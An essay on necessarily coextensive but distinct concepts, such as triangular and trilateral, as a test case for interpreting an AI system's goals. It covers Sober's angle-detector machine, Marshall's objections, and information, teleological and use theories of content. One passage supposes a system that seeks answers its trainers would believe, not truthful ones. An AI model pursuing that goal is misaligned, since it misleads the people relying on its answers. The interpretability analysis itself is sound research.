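# Necessarily coextensive but distinct concepts as a test case for reading an AI system's goals

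## Concepts that apply to the same things in every possible case

Two concepts are *necessarily coextensive* when they apply to exactly the same things in every possible case. The usual example in philosophy is "triangular" and "trilateral". A triangular figure has three angles, a trilateral figure has three sides, and no polygon could have one feature without the other. The two words still seem to differ in meaning, since an angle is not a side.

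The concepts of a three-angled figure and a three-sided figure also provide a test case for a newer problem, identifying an AI system's goals. Suppose an engineer trains a system to produce triangles, and it always does. Some state inside its network determines which figures count as success. That state might represent figures with three angles or figures with three sides, and a complete record of everything the system ever draws or rejects would fit both descriptions equally well. Researchers want to find out what more capable systems are aiming at, and they report their findings in human words. The triangle example shows on a small scale how such a report could match a system's goal in every possible case and perhaps still misdescribe it.

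### Extension, intension and sense

The *extension* of a concept is the set of actual things it applies to. Its *intension* is what it applies to in each possible case, including the actual one. Its *sense* is the way it presents what it applies to. For example, "triangular" presents figures by their angles, while "trilateral" presents them by their sides.

Gottlob Frege separated sense from reference in 1892. In his stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* discusses at length, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, so someone can learn something from being told that they are the same. In 1947, Rudolf Carnap gave intension its modern form by treating a predicate's intension as an assignment of an extension to each complete description of how things might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia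 of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), Max Cresswell coined "hyperintensional" in 1975 for positions in a sentence where replacing an expression with a logically equivalent one can make a true sentence false.

Philosophers now use Cresswell's word more broadly, calling something *hyperintensional* if it is sensitive to differences between necessarily equivalent contents. Belief is the clearest example. Swapping "triangular" for "trilateral" after "necessarily" doesn't change whether a sentence is true, but swapping them after "John believes that" can, because John may have counted a figure's corners and never thought about its sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) makes this point in explaining why sameness of intension looks too weak a standard for sameness of meaning.

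Many writers use "intension" for meaning in general, as Quine (1951) does in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Pruss (2020), in *Hyperintensional vagueness*, uses it in the narrower way that is now common, and gives tests for differences in extension and intension in the comments under the post. Concepts F and G differ in extension if some F is not a G or some G is not an F. They differ in intension if *possibly* some F is not a G or some G is not an F. "Human" and "human less than 10 feet tall" have the same extension, as far as anyone knows, but a taller human is possible, so their intensions differ. "Polygon with three sides" and "polygon with three corners" have the same extension and the same intension, but Pruss holds that they are different concepts.

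One reader of Pruss's post disputed that last claim, at least for a similar set of definitions of "bachelor". The definitions seemed exactly synonymous to this reader, who thought that anyone who accepted one while denying another would have to be irrational or ignorant of a word. Pruss answered that a person can grasp one definition without having a concept that another requires, so the definitions cannot express the same thing. This reply works better for triangles than for bachelors, because someone can count the points where a figure pricks a finger without ever attending to the edges between them.

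A more serious doubt is about what kind of difference this is. Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, defends the view that being triangular and being trilateral are the same property, and extends it even to pairs that apply to the same things only by accident. But Guigon doesn't deny that the words differ in meaning. "Triangular" connotes a figure's relation to its angles and "trilateral" its relation to its sides, and Guigon grants that those relations are distinct. On this view, the mistake is to infer two properties in the world from two meanings in the language. The question about the triangle-maker is how its goal presents triangles, not how many properties triangles have, so one can accept everything Guigon says about properties and still ask it.

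Quine complained that nobody has a clear standard for when we have two meanings and when we have one. Later philosophers have proposed standards, but they disagree about how fine the distinctions should be. On George Bealer's proposal, two properties are the same only if they result from the same basic properties by the same logical operations. A theory of this kind can even distinguish "P and Q" from "Q and P". The difference between *equilateral triangle* and *equiangular triangle* doesn't depend on such fine distinctions. One concept is built from *side* and the other from *angle*, which don't apply to the same things, so the two differ in sense if any necessarily coextensive concepts do.

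### Grades of agreement

Concepts can agree more or less firmly, and the firmness decides what could ever pull them apart.

Two concepts agree most weakly when they only happen to apply to the same things. Quine's example was "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which he described as "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". Insects are an exception, since they have a heart of sorts and, strictly speaking, no kidneys. But even if every actual creature had both organs or neither, an animal with a heart and some other way of cleaning its blood is clearly possible. The two concepts differ on that animal, so a researcher need only describe or simulate it to test which one a system is using.

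Two concepts can also apply to the same things because of the laws of nature. A classical gas has a temperature of 300 kelvin when its molecules have a mean kinetic energy of about 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and no laboratory will produce a sample with only one of these properties. Whether some possible case separates them depends on what one takes temperature to be. If it is whatever makes thermometers rise and hands feel warm, a world with other laws could pair the same temperature with a different energy. Some philosophers of science hold instead that temperature in a gas is identical to mean kinetic energy, and on that view such a world would contain something else that feels like heat.

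The concepts of water and H₂O agree even more firmly, though chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H₂O. For a long time people could think about water without any thought of hydrogen. Guigon remarks that quenching thirst was once part of the meaning of "water" but not of "H₂O". Putnam (1973) used a story about Twin Earth to argue that water could not have turned out to be something else. Twin Earth is like our planet except that its rivers and taps run with a liquid of different composition. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", but on Putnam's account, visitors from Earth who analysed it would report that it is not water in their sense of the word. If he is right, as most philosophers since have thought, no possible case contains water that is not H₂O, and any case that seems to contains a different liquid. The two concepts are then necessarily coextensive.

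The concepts triangular and trilateral also apply to the same things in every possible case, but one can prove this without examining actual triangles. There is no story like Twin Earth to explain away, because any attempt to describe a three-sided polygon with four angles fails when one tries to draw it.

"Possible" has to mean "permitted by mathematics" here, which is a substantive assumption. Carnap described each possible case by assigning truth or falsity to every basic sentence of a language. Quine objected that this method fails if the basic sentences are not independent of one another. If they include both "John is a bachelor" and "John is married", some description makes both true. Likewise, if "triangular" and "trilateral" were unrelated basic predicates, some description would contain a triangular figure that is not trilateral, and it would be free of contradiction only because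 it leaves out the geometry.

### Which figures are in question

So far, the figures have been assumed to be polygons. The *domain*, the range of cases used to compare two concepts, is closed plane figures whose sides are finitely many straight segments. The segments touch only at their ends, two to a corner, and no two neighbours lie in one straight line.

Over this domain, the proof works by counting the ends of the sides. A figure with n sides has 2n ends, because each side has two. The figure is closed, so every end meets exactly one other end, and each meeting makes one corner with one interior angle. The number of angles is therefore 2n/2 = n, which means a figure has three angles if and only if it has three sides.

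The result changes if the figure is open. An open chain of n segments has two free ends, and the other 2n − 2 ends meet in pairs, which gives n − 1 angles. An open chain with three sides therefore has two angles, and one with three angles has four sides, so "three-angled" and "three-sided" never apply to the same open chain. Curves raise a different problem. The outline of a running track, for example, consists of two straights and two bends but has no corners.

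The other conditions in the definition are needed for the same reason. If sides could cross, a five-pointed star drawn in five strokes would have five sides, five points and five crossings, and we would have to decide which of the points and crossings count as angles.

A claim that two concepts are necessarily coextensive is incomplete unless it specifies the domain. Pruss avoids this problem by including "polygon" in both definitions, which excludes open chains. This is fair for the English word "triangle", but less obviously fair for a state inside a machine, which might track the number of sides without representing whether the figure is closed. Suppose a system draws a square with a pen. After three strokes, the page has three sides and two angles. If the system's goal were three sides, it would stop there, but if its goal were three angles, it would continue. The two goals are therefore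 not necessarily coextensive for that system, and an observer could distinguish them by watching when it stops. The difficult case arises only if the system's concept applies solely to finished polygons, and someone has to establish whether it does.

### The triangle-maker's goal

A system's *goal concept* is the concept, in the system's own terms, that fixes which outcomes it pursues. *Goal reading* is finding that concept inside the system and stating it in human terms. Both definitions assume that a state in a network can have content that human words capture more or less well. This assumption has precedent. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024), for instance, applies Frege's and Russell's theories of meaning to the internal representations of language models. Theories of content, which are philosophers' accounts of how anything comes to represent anything, address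 what could make such a state mean "three-angled" and not "three-sided".

In most disputes over a system's goal, the rival readings differ in what they apply to. For example, a system might seek truthful answers or answers that its trainers believe. These readings give the same result on nearly all the training data but differ on any falsehood that the trainers would believe, so a researcher can construct such a falsehood and see how the system responds. Scientists routinely test hypotheses this way, by finding a case on which the hypotheses differ. If the test fails to settle the matter, one can always suspect that a better case was available.

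The concepts triangular and trilateral differ in sense but apply to the same polygons in every possible case, so testing a system on more polygons cannot show which concept it uses. Any evidence that favours one reading over the other must come from something else, such as how the system arrives at its verdicts. The philosopher Elliott Sober's machine that responds to angles and not to sides is an early attempt to build a difference of that kind. Triangles make a better test than water and H₂O because the facts about them are simple and everyone agrees on them. A failure to detect a difference between water and H₂O might reflect only the system's ignorance of chemistry, or the researcher's uncertainty about what Twin Earth shows.

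Pruss observes that the English word "triangle" is ambiguous between a three-sided polygon and a three-angled one. Its etymology favours angles, but etymology is a poor guide to meaning. A researcher who says that the system's goal is "to make triangles" is therefore right on either reading, but has not specified whether the goal concerns sides or angles.

People sometimes respond differently to two descriptions that must be true in the same cases. They are readier to expect success when told they have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding than when told they have a 60 per cent chance of failing. So it is not safe to assume that a difference in sense never affects behaviour. A person who wants triangles on the page gets them whether the network is after three angles or three sides, so the difference may not matter. If it does matter, could any test on the network detect which one it is after?

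## Sober's machine that responds to angles and not to sides

The triangle-maker must contain something that determines which figures count as success. In 1982, the philosopher Elliott Sober described a machine that could do this. It takes in pieces of wire and lets out only triangles. Sober argued that a triangle gets through because it has three angles, not because it has three sides, even though no closed figure could have one property without the other. If he is right, an engineer could build a device that responds to whether a figure is triangular and not to whether it is trilateral.

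Sober was writing about properties, not the meanings of words. Many philosophers already agreed that two predicates with different meanings can pick out the same property, as Sober notes in the abstract on PhilPeople. But they usually held that logically equivalent predicates must pick out the same property, and Sober set out to deny this.

### How the machine works

Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, describes the machine before criticising the argument that Sober drew from it. The machine consists of two detectors in a row. The first, the *closure detector*, passes on a piece of wire if and only if the wire is a closed plane figure with only straight sides, however many. The wire then enters the *angle detector*, which lets it out if and only if it has three angles. The angle detector can also take several straight-sided wires at once, and it then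 responds to their total number of angles.

Tests on triangles alone couldn't show whether the angle detector responds to angles or to sides, but tests on other wires can. An open wire with four straight sides has three bends, and the detector lets it out. Joining the free ends makes a quadrilateral, which still has four sides but now has four angles, and the detector stops it. The detector also lets out three unconnected wires with one bend each, which have six sides in total.

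A mirror machine has the same closure detector, followed by a *side detector* that lets wires out if and only if they have three straight sides between them. The table shows what each detector does when someone feeds wires into it directly, and what each whole machine does.

| Input | Sides | Angles | Angle detector alone | Side detector alone | Sober's machine | Mirror machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
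| Triangle | 3 | 3 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Closed quadrilateral | 4 | 4 | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Open wire with four sides | 4 | 3 | passes | stops | stops | stops |
| Open wire with three sides | 3 | 2 | stops | passes | stops | stops |
| Three separate wires with one bend each | 6 | 3 | passes | stops | stops | stops |

The angle detector and the side detector would give different results for the last three inputs, but the closure detector stops all three before they reach either one. Let C be the set of inputs that the closure detector passes, A the set of inputs with three angles, and S the set with three sides. Sober's machine passes the inputs in C ∩ A, and the mirror machine passes those in C ∩ S. A closed figure with n straight sides has n angles, so C ∩ A = C ∩ S even though A ≠ S, and the two machines give the same result for every piece of wire.

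### Sober's argument

Suppose a piece of wire goes into Sober's machine and comes out at the other end. Sober says the machine let it out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it was one with three sides.

Sober supports this answer with two principles about a machine in which a device that responds only to property P feeds into a device that responds only to property Q. First, the whole machine responds to the combined property P-and-Q. Second, if the later device does not respond to some property R, the whole machine does not respond to P-and-R, provided that neither P nor R implies the other. Let P be *closed and straight-sided*, Q be *having three angles* and R be *having three sides*. It follows that the machine responds to triangles as three-angled figures and not as three-sided ones.

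The last step uses Leibniz's law: if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Being a triangle caused the output and being a trilateral did not, so they cannot be the same property. Berent Enç published a similar argument in the same year, in a paper on the intentional states of mechanical devices.

### One property or two

Sober argued against the *modal theory* of properties, on which two properties are identical if and only if they are necessarily coextensive. Marshall counts Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis and Frank Jackson among its supporters. The ethics literature sometimes calls the theory "Hume's dictum", a name that Moberger (2019) adopts in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*.

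According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis took properties to be sets of actual and possible objects. Having a heart and having a kidney are therefore different properties even if the same actual creatures have both, because some possible creatures have only one. Triangularity and trilaterality have all the same possible instances, so on this view they are a single property.

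The modal theory has the advantage of positing fewer properties. Jackson and Bart Streumer, who both defend it, worry that without it there would be absurdly many properties, since there is no limit to the necessarily coextensive predicates we can invent. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, answers that opponents of the theory need only hold that *some* of these predicates pick out different properties. Suikkanen finds Sober's example appealing, but concedes that it remains controversial and did not convince Jackson.

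The modal theory also has some odd consequences. Moberger discusses Derek Parfit's example of being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of four. Only the number two could have either property, so the theory treats them as one. The consequences are worse for properties that nothing could have. Nothing could be a round square or a triangular square, so the theory treats these as one property too. That is hard to believe, since a thing would have to be round to have the first and triangular to have the second.

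On the rival *structured theory*, facts have parts, much as sentences do. The fact that W has three angles contains angularity, and the fact that W has three sides does not, so they are different facts. One can write triangularity as the pair ⟨three, angle of⟩ and trilaterality as the pair ⟨three, side of⟩. These pairs differ in their second member, even though both pick out the same figures.

Marshall thinks this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Facts might be structured like sentences, but they might also be structured like pictures, and any picture of W as a closed figure with three angles is also a picture of it as a closed figure with three sides. The structured theory also implies that "W is self-identical" and "W is identical to W" express different facts, because the sentences contain different predicates, even though they seem to express the same fact.

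Supporters of the modal theory can still explain why someone might accept that W has three angles but doubt that it has three sides. Marshall notes that they can say the two sentences present one fact in different ways. Like Guigon, they can hold that there is only one property and still ask how the triangle-maker's goal presents it.

Sober's machine seemed to offer a way past this standoff because the example relies on causation, and people who disagree about the structure of facts should still be able to agree about what causes what.

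### Fixing a time

Marshall's first objection is that Sober's claim must specify a time. W still has three angles after it comes out of the machine, but its having them at that point doesn't affect the machine. If W is in the closure detector at time t₁, is in the angle detector at t₂, and comes out at t₃, then the cause of its coming out must be a fact about W at either t₁ or t₂.

At t₂, the angle detector lets W out because W has three angles. If W is blue, we would not say that its having three angles *and being blue* caused the output, since colour makes no difference to the detector. Marshall argues that being a *closed, straight-sided figure* with three angles likewise includes more than the cause. The closure detector has already operated by t₂, and the angle detector would have let out an open wire with three angles too. This leaves having three angles as the cause. The modal theory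 already distinguishes having three angles from having three sides, because open wires can have either without the other.

Combining the times, so that the cause is W's being closed at t₁ and having three angles at t₂, does not threaten the modal theory. The matching fact about sides is that W was closed at t₁ and had three sides at t₂. These facts are not necessarily equivalent, since a triangle could spring open at one corner between the detectors and arrive with three sides and two angles, so the modal theory allows a difference between them.

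### The exclusion argument

That leaves t₁, when W is still in the closure detector. According to Marshall, W's being closed and straight-sided at t₁ causes it to be in the angle detector at t₂, and its having three angles at t₁ causes it to have three angles at t₂. These two effects together cause the output at t₃. So W's being a closed straight-sided figure at t₁ and its having three angles at t₁ are separate, joint causes of the output.

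Sober's argument needs a single fact that combines the two, that W is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles. According to Marshall, this combined fact causes neither of the intermediate steps, because it contains more than either step requires, so it has no place in the chain. Marshall supports this with a principle of *causal exclusion*, on which only one set of facts at any given time can be the complete cause of an effect. The exception is when two independent processes lead to the same effect, as when a match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to a house. The two separate facts about W, with whatever background conditions they need, already make up the complete cause.

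This seems a strained reason for denying that W came out because it was a triangle. If two facts together cause something, their conjunction naturally seems to cause it too, and philosophers who think so reject the exclusion principle. Marshall allows for this and argues that Sober's argument fails even without the principle.

The argument works only if W's being triangular is a cause and its being trilateral is not. But if the modal theory is true, "W is a closed figure with three angles" and "W is a closed figure with three sides" state the same fact, so if that fact is a cause under one description, it is a cause under the other. One might reply that the three-sided fact can't be a cause because no part of the machine counts sides, but this assumes that there are two facts, which is what the machine was supposed to show.

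Sober's principle about P-and-R would fill the gap. Marshall examines a closely related principle, that if a conjunction of two facts is part of the cause of something, then the two facts acting together are part of its cause. Having three sides and being closed did not act together to produce W, so on this principle their conjunction did not cause the output.

The principle conflicts with the modal theory even without the machine. On that theory, a fact is identical to the conjunction of itself and anything it guarantees. Suzy's throwing a rock guarantees the trivial fact that she either throws it or does not. If her throw broke a window, the principle would make that trivial fact part of the cause, which is absurd. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore already reject the modal theory, so Marshall concludes that the machine adds nothing.

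A defender of Sober could reply that the principle is believable because of examples like the machine. That is fair, since people often come to accept general principles by thinking about cases. But it would not persuade supporters of the modal theory, because they do not share Sober's judgement about the machine.

### What would have happened otherwise

Many philosophers test for causes by asking what would have happened without them. In Lewis's first account of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Marshall applies this test to the machine.

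If W had not been a closed straight-sided figure with three angles at t₁, either the closure detector would have stopped it because it was not closed and straight-sided, or the angle detector would have stopped it because it had some other number of angles. W's being triangular therefore passes the test. W's being trilateral passes too. If W had not been a closed straight-sided figure with three sides, either the closure detector would have stopped it, or it would have been a closed straight-sided figure with some other number of sides. In the latter case it would also have had some other number of angles, so the angle detector would have stopped it.

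On the standard account, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, we judge what would have happened without some fact by looking at the possible cases without it that are most like the actual one. W is not triangular in exactly the cases where it is not trilateral, so the two questions have the same answer for any machine or network.

Impossible cases might distinguish the two machines. If both were fed a closed straight-sided figure with three angles and four sides, it seems that Sober's machine would pass it and the mirror machine would stop it. On the standard account, however, every statement about what would happen in an impossible case is automatically true, including that Sober's machine would stop this figure. Some philosophers think the standard account is wrong here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Daniel Nolan's example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle,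 which is mathematically impossible. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have. If some claims about impossible cases are true and others false, then the two machines differ in what they would do. But a supporter of the modal theory who accepts the standard account has no reason to grant this.

The last step of Sober's argument assumes that properties with different causal powers are distinct. Clarke (2019), in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism*, uses the causal approach against Sober's conclusion, arguing that if causes are what make a difference to their effects, and if causal powers determine which properties are identical, then necessarily coextensive properties are identical. Keeping Sober's conclusion therefore requires rejecting one of those two assumptions.

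### Two machines for circles

Perhaps triangles are a poor example. A referee suggested that Marshall consider circles, which one can describe in two ways. A circle is a closed plane figure whose points are all the same distance from some point. It is also a closed plane figure of constant curvature, meaning it bends equally sharply and in the same direction everywhere along its length. Neither description mentions a number of sides or angles, which can differ in an open wire.

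One machine has a separate curvature detector for each point of the wire. The detectors send their readings to a central processor, and the machine lets the wire out if all the readings are equal. It seems to respond to curvature and not to distance. But according to Marshall, the causes we can establish are separate facts about the points: this point has curvature C, that point has curvature C, and so on. Asking whether the general fact of constant curvature was also a cause raises the exclusion problem again. Even if it was a cause, a supporter of the modal theory will say that it is the same fact as the one about equal distances.

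The other machine has a straight rod of adjustable length. The machine places the rod inside the figure, holds one end still and extends the other until it touches the wire. The rod then swings round at that length. If it makes a full turn without moving the wire or losing contact, the machine lets the wire out. This machine seems to respond to distance, since the rod's length is the distance. Marshall replies that one could equally say it measures curvature, because the rod would also fail to complete its turn if the curvature varied.

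Marshall uses these cases to pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to repair Sober's argument. If a machine has several detectors that measure different aspects of the input, the argument faces the exclusion problem, and the rival cause is hard to rule out. If it has only one kind of detector, like the rod, there is little reason to think it responds to one description rather than the other.

The dilemma is persuasive about causes and properties, but the two circle machines still work differently. The curvature machine produces a curvature reading for each point and compares the readings, while the rod machine never produces one. An engineer could stop the curvature machine from recognising circles by breaking a single point detector, a part the rod machine doesn't have.

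### Parts that differ inside wholes that agree

Marshall's objections do not affect the table of wires. Marshall accepts that the angle detector responds to whether its input has three angles and not to whether it has three sides, but disputes whether this gives the whole machine a cause that involves angles and not sides, and whether the case shows two properties. Someone who thinks that triangularity and trilaterality are one property can still agree that the angle detector passes an open four-sided wire and the side detector stops it.

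A neural network could have the same arrangement. One group of its units might respond to whether a drawing is closed and another to the number of corners. The network would accept a drawing only if it was closed and had three corners. Another network might use the number of sides instead. Both would accept the same drawings, so training that rewarded only correct verdicts would reward them equally. But given an open zigzag with three corners and four sides, the first network's counting units would register three and the second's would register four.

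How hard this difference would be to find depends on how the parts connect. In Sober's machine, the closure detector comes first, so in normal use no open wire reaches the angle detector. Testing the angle detector on one requires bypassing the closure detector, which in a network would mean overwriting part of its internal activity. If the two checks run side by side, an open zigzag reaches both, and a researcher can record how the counting units respond without changing anything, even though the network rejects the drawing.

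A trained network may not have such parts. Like the rod, it might rely on something that accompanies three angles and three sides equally, such as a drawing's overall resemblance to the triangles in its training data. Then no group of units would be related to angles as the angle detector is. Even a network that does count corners might pass on only a yes or no. The state its goal depends on could then be exactly like the one in a network that counts sides.

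## What could make an internal state mean "three-angled" and not "three-sided"

The *angle network* checks whether an outline is closed and counts its corners, while the *side network* checks closure and counts sides. Each has a final state that switches on when the outline is closed and the count is three. In a triangle-maker, this state marks a drawing as a success.

The two final states switch on for the same polygons in every possible case. They are different *vehicles* (the physical or computational states that do the representing). Whether they also differ in *content* (what they represent) depends on what gives a state its content.

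### Information

One theory starts from what a state shows about the world. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined information by means of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain and the driver did not know it already.

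Dretske required a probability of 1 because a lower threshold causes problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make F and G each 0.91 probable but make "F and G" less than 0.9 probable. It would then carry the information that F and the information that G, but not the information that both hold. Information would also be lost along a chain of signals, even if every link met the threshold.

Let A be the event that a figure has three angles and S the event that it has three sides. Among closed, straight-sided figures, A and S are the same event, so P(A | r, k) = P(S | r, k) and P(A | k) = P(S | k) for any r and k. Any signal that carries the information that a figure has three angles therefore carries the information that it has three sides. Lowering the threshold doesn't distinguish them, because A and S still have the same probabilities. A receiver's ignorance of geometry doesn't distinguish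 them either, because these probabilities describe how the signal depends on the figure.

Both final states carry much other information, including that the figure's angles add up to 180 degrees, since only triangles have that property among these figures. Dretske accepted such results. A signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle, and he thought this was one way information differs from the meaning of a sentence.

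But when the angle network's counting units show a count of three, the drawing may be a triangle or an open zigzag with four sides. This count guarantees three angles but not three sides, so by Dretske's definition it carries information about angles only.

The information an angle detector carries depends on how it is connected to the other parts of the system. Dretske held that we can speak of information only if we treat some conditions as fixed, which he called *channel conditions*. When we read a voltmeter, for example, we assume that its spring has not lost its stiffness. In Sober's machine, the closure detector comes before the angle detector. If we treat the closure detector's working as a channel condition, only closed figures can reach the angle detector, so its response also carries the information that the figure has three sides. In a network that ran the two detectors in parallel,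 the same angle detector would carry information only about angles. It is odd that moving the closure detector would change what the angle detector represents, since the angle detector itself would work as before.

### Dretske's orders of intentionality

Dretske knew that beliefs draw finer distinctions than information does, and he described three orders of *intentionality*, or being about something. At the first order, a neural state can carry the information that a ball is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if every sphere nearby happens to be plastic, because the state does not depend on what the ball is made of. At the second, a state can represent F without representing G even though a law of nature ties them together. At the third, it can do so even where F and G go together as a matter of logic or meaning. Believing that a figure has three angles without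 believing that it has three sides requires the third order. Turner (2014) reports that Dretske used only the first order to explain the cognitive states of machines and used the two higher orders to explain human knowledge.

Dretske thought that learning could distinguish between properties that occur together. When a child learns to recognise water, every sample also contains oxygen atoms, so every signal the child learns from carries information about oxygen too. Dretske answered that the child has not become sensitive to that information. A parent could show this by offering rust or air, which contain oxygen but which the child would not take for water. What matters is which properties of the signal cause the response. Suppose a friend arranges to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern causes you to believe that the friend has arrived, the information has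 caused the belief, whereas a fly on the door leaves because of the noise.

The oxygen test has no counterpart for triangles, since no polygon has three angles and some other number of sides. But Dretske's point about causes still applies to the drawing, because corners and strokes are different marks on the page. Erasing the corners leaves three separate strokes, and erasing the middles of the sides leaves three bends. Corners cause the angle network's response, and strokes cause the side network's.

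This doesn't give the final states different contents. Dretske used the properties of the signal to decide which information the learner responds to, but in drawings of polygons, three corners and three strokes carry the same information. Different evidence may lead to states with the same content, just as two detectives may identify the same burglar, one from footprints and the other from fingerprints.

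The definition also has trouble with geometry. The probability that every three-angled polygon has three sides is 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can carry this fact as information, yet pupils learn it. Dretske restricted his account of knowledge to facts that could have been otherwise, which avoids the problem but doesn't explain what the pupils learn.

### Selection and reward

*Teleological* theories hold that a state's content depends on what the system has the function of doing, and they usually explain functions by a history of selection. These theories can explain how a state misrepresents something. If the function of a frog's visual state is to respond to flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. If the state meant whatever caused it, the frog would be representing the pellet correctly. Several of these theories allow learning to give a state its function,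 so they could apply to a trained network.

Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot favour detecting one property over another if the two always occur together. If all the flies in a frog's pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is, a device that detects flies also detects small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. The standard reply is that selection favours a trait because of some of its effects and not others. Hearts pump and thump, but it was the pumping that helped our ancestors survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor then argued that this reply still fails for properties that always occur together because of logic or natural law, such as being triangular and being trilateral.

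Training by reward shows the problem clearly. Suppose a trainer gives a network 1 for a correct verdict v on a drawing x and 0 for a wrong one:

R(x, v) = 1 if v is "yes" and x is a triangle, or if v is "no" and x is not a triangle. Otherwise, R(x, v) = 0.

Both networks give the same output for every input, so they earn equal rewards. Replacing "is a triangle" with "has three angles" or "has three sides" in the reward function leaves every reward unchanged. The trainer may have been thinking of angles, but this doesn't change how training adjusts the network.

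Training may still be more likely to produce a network that counts corners than one that counts sides, for instance if corners are easier to pick out from an array of pixels. This would explain why a particular network counts corners, but it would not show that the trainer rewarded it for finding three-angled figures rather than three-sided ones.

Karen Neander, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and has a teleological theory of her own, replies that the answer depends on whether the two properties have different causal powers. If they don't, then on a common view of properties they are one property, and a theory of what states refer to has nothing to distinguish. The thoughts "triangular" and "trilateral" must then differ in some other way. They might have different vehicles or play different roles in reasoning, or one might contain the concept of an angle where the other contains the concept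 of a side. If the causal powers do differ, a system can be sensitive to one property and not the other, and selection can favour only a sensitivity the system has. Neander uses this to argue that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Its eyes cannot detect nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it.

For the counting units, the second part of the reply works well. The angle network's counter responds to corners and ignores the number of sides, and training preserved it because that response was useful. For the final states, the reply depends on whether being triangular and being trilateral differ in their causal powers. Sober's machine was meant to show that they do, but Marshall's objections leave the question unsettled. This may not be a problem for Neander, since teleological theories generally aim to explain what a state refers to, not how the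 state presents it. But someone trying to read a triangle-maker's goal needs to know both.

Even the argument from sensitivity is open to doubt. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Ganson's objection that vision can represent how far away something is by using cues that accompany distance but have no causal connection with it. If that is right, a system can represent one thing by responding to another, and the angle network might represent three-sidedness by responding to corners.

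On Nicholas Shea's theory, which the revised entry also describes, a state's content depends on how the mechanism works as well as what it achieves. The content comes partly from a relation to the world that the mechanism exploits. That relation may be a correlation, which can't distinguish three angles from three sides, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Suppose the angle network traces an outline, and its counter goes up by one at each corner. The steps of the counter then mirror the order of the corners, but they also mirror the order of the sides, since each corner can be paired with the side that follows it. To say that the steps stand for corners, one has to add that they happen at the corners, which is a fact about what causes them.

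### The property that explains the others

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga tries to determine what a state represents from how the candidate properties relate to one another. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire when a small target crosses its field of view in the right direction, and the dragonfly then catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose it eats only mosquitoes. The neurons might represent a mosquito, something small, or something nutritious, since all these properties helped the hunt succeed. Artiga calls this *vertical* indeterminacy because the properties belong to the same thing at the same time. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns different points along a causal path, such as the mosquito and the light it reflects into the eye.

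Artiga proposes that a state represents whichever candidate property best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why something is both small and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious. So on this proposal, the neurons represent a mosquito.

The earlier proof derived n angles from n sides, but it works equally well in reverse, since every angle has two arms and every side is an arm of two angles. It therefore doesn't show whether having three sides explains having three angles or the other way round. If neither property explains the other better, Artiga's rule for ties includes both in the content, and both final states represent a figure with three angles and three sides.

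Artiga's method compares properties of figures, and the two networks deal with the same figures. It therefore cannot assign their final states different contents unless the properties that made the networks successful were already different. For example, one might argue that sides come first because a corner exists only where two sides meet. This would count for Artiga, who takes explanations to rest on how things in the world depend on one another. But then both final states would represent three-sidedness, including the one in the network that never counts sides.

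Perhaps the state doesn't mean one rather than the other. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a state can have several candidate contents without any of them being the right one. In Bergman's view, content has three roles: it sets a standard that a state can fail to meet, it makes sense of the behaviour that the state produces, and it is something that the state indicates. This would be a very mild case of indeterminacy, because "three-angled" and "three-sided" fill all three roles equally well for the final states. The same drawings count as errors, the same drawing behaviour makes sense, and the same figures are present when the states are on.

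This indeterminacy may be less plausible for a goal than for the state of a frog's visual system. The revised encyclopedia entry notes that Bergman does not expect it to spread to human beliefs and desires, because their relations to other beliefs and desires make their content determinate. Whether a network's goal is more like the frog's state or a person's desire in this respect depends on how much else the network represents.

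### What the state leads to

Theories that explain content by *use* start from a network's other representations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sorts much of the philosophical work on content into information principles, which concern what causes a state, and use principles, which concern what the state causes. The simplest use principle for desire is that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. A triangle-maker built on either network acts in ways that produce triangles, so this principle does not distinguish the two networks.

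*Inferential role* theories draw finer distinctions. They identify a concept by the conclusions a thinker draws from it and, on many versions, by the steps that lead to it. Suppose the angle network's final state makes the positions of the corners available to a routine that measures angles, while the side network's final state makes lengths available to a routine that adds up a perimeter. The two states then have different roles, and so different contents. But if each final state is only a yes or no, and both feed the same instruction to stop drawing, their effects are the same, and only a theory that includes the steps leading into a state could still distinguish them.

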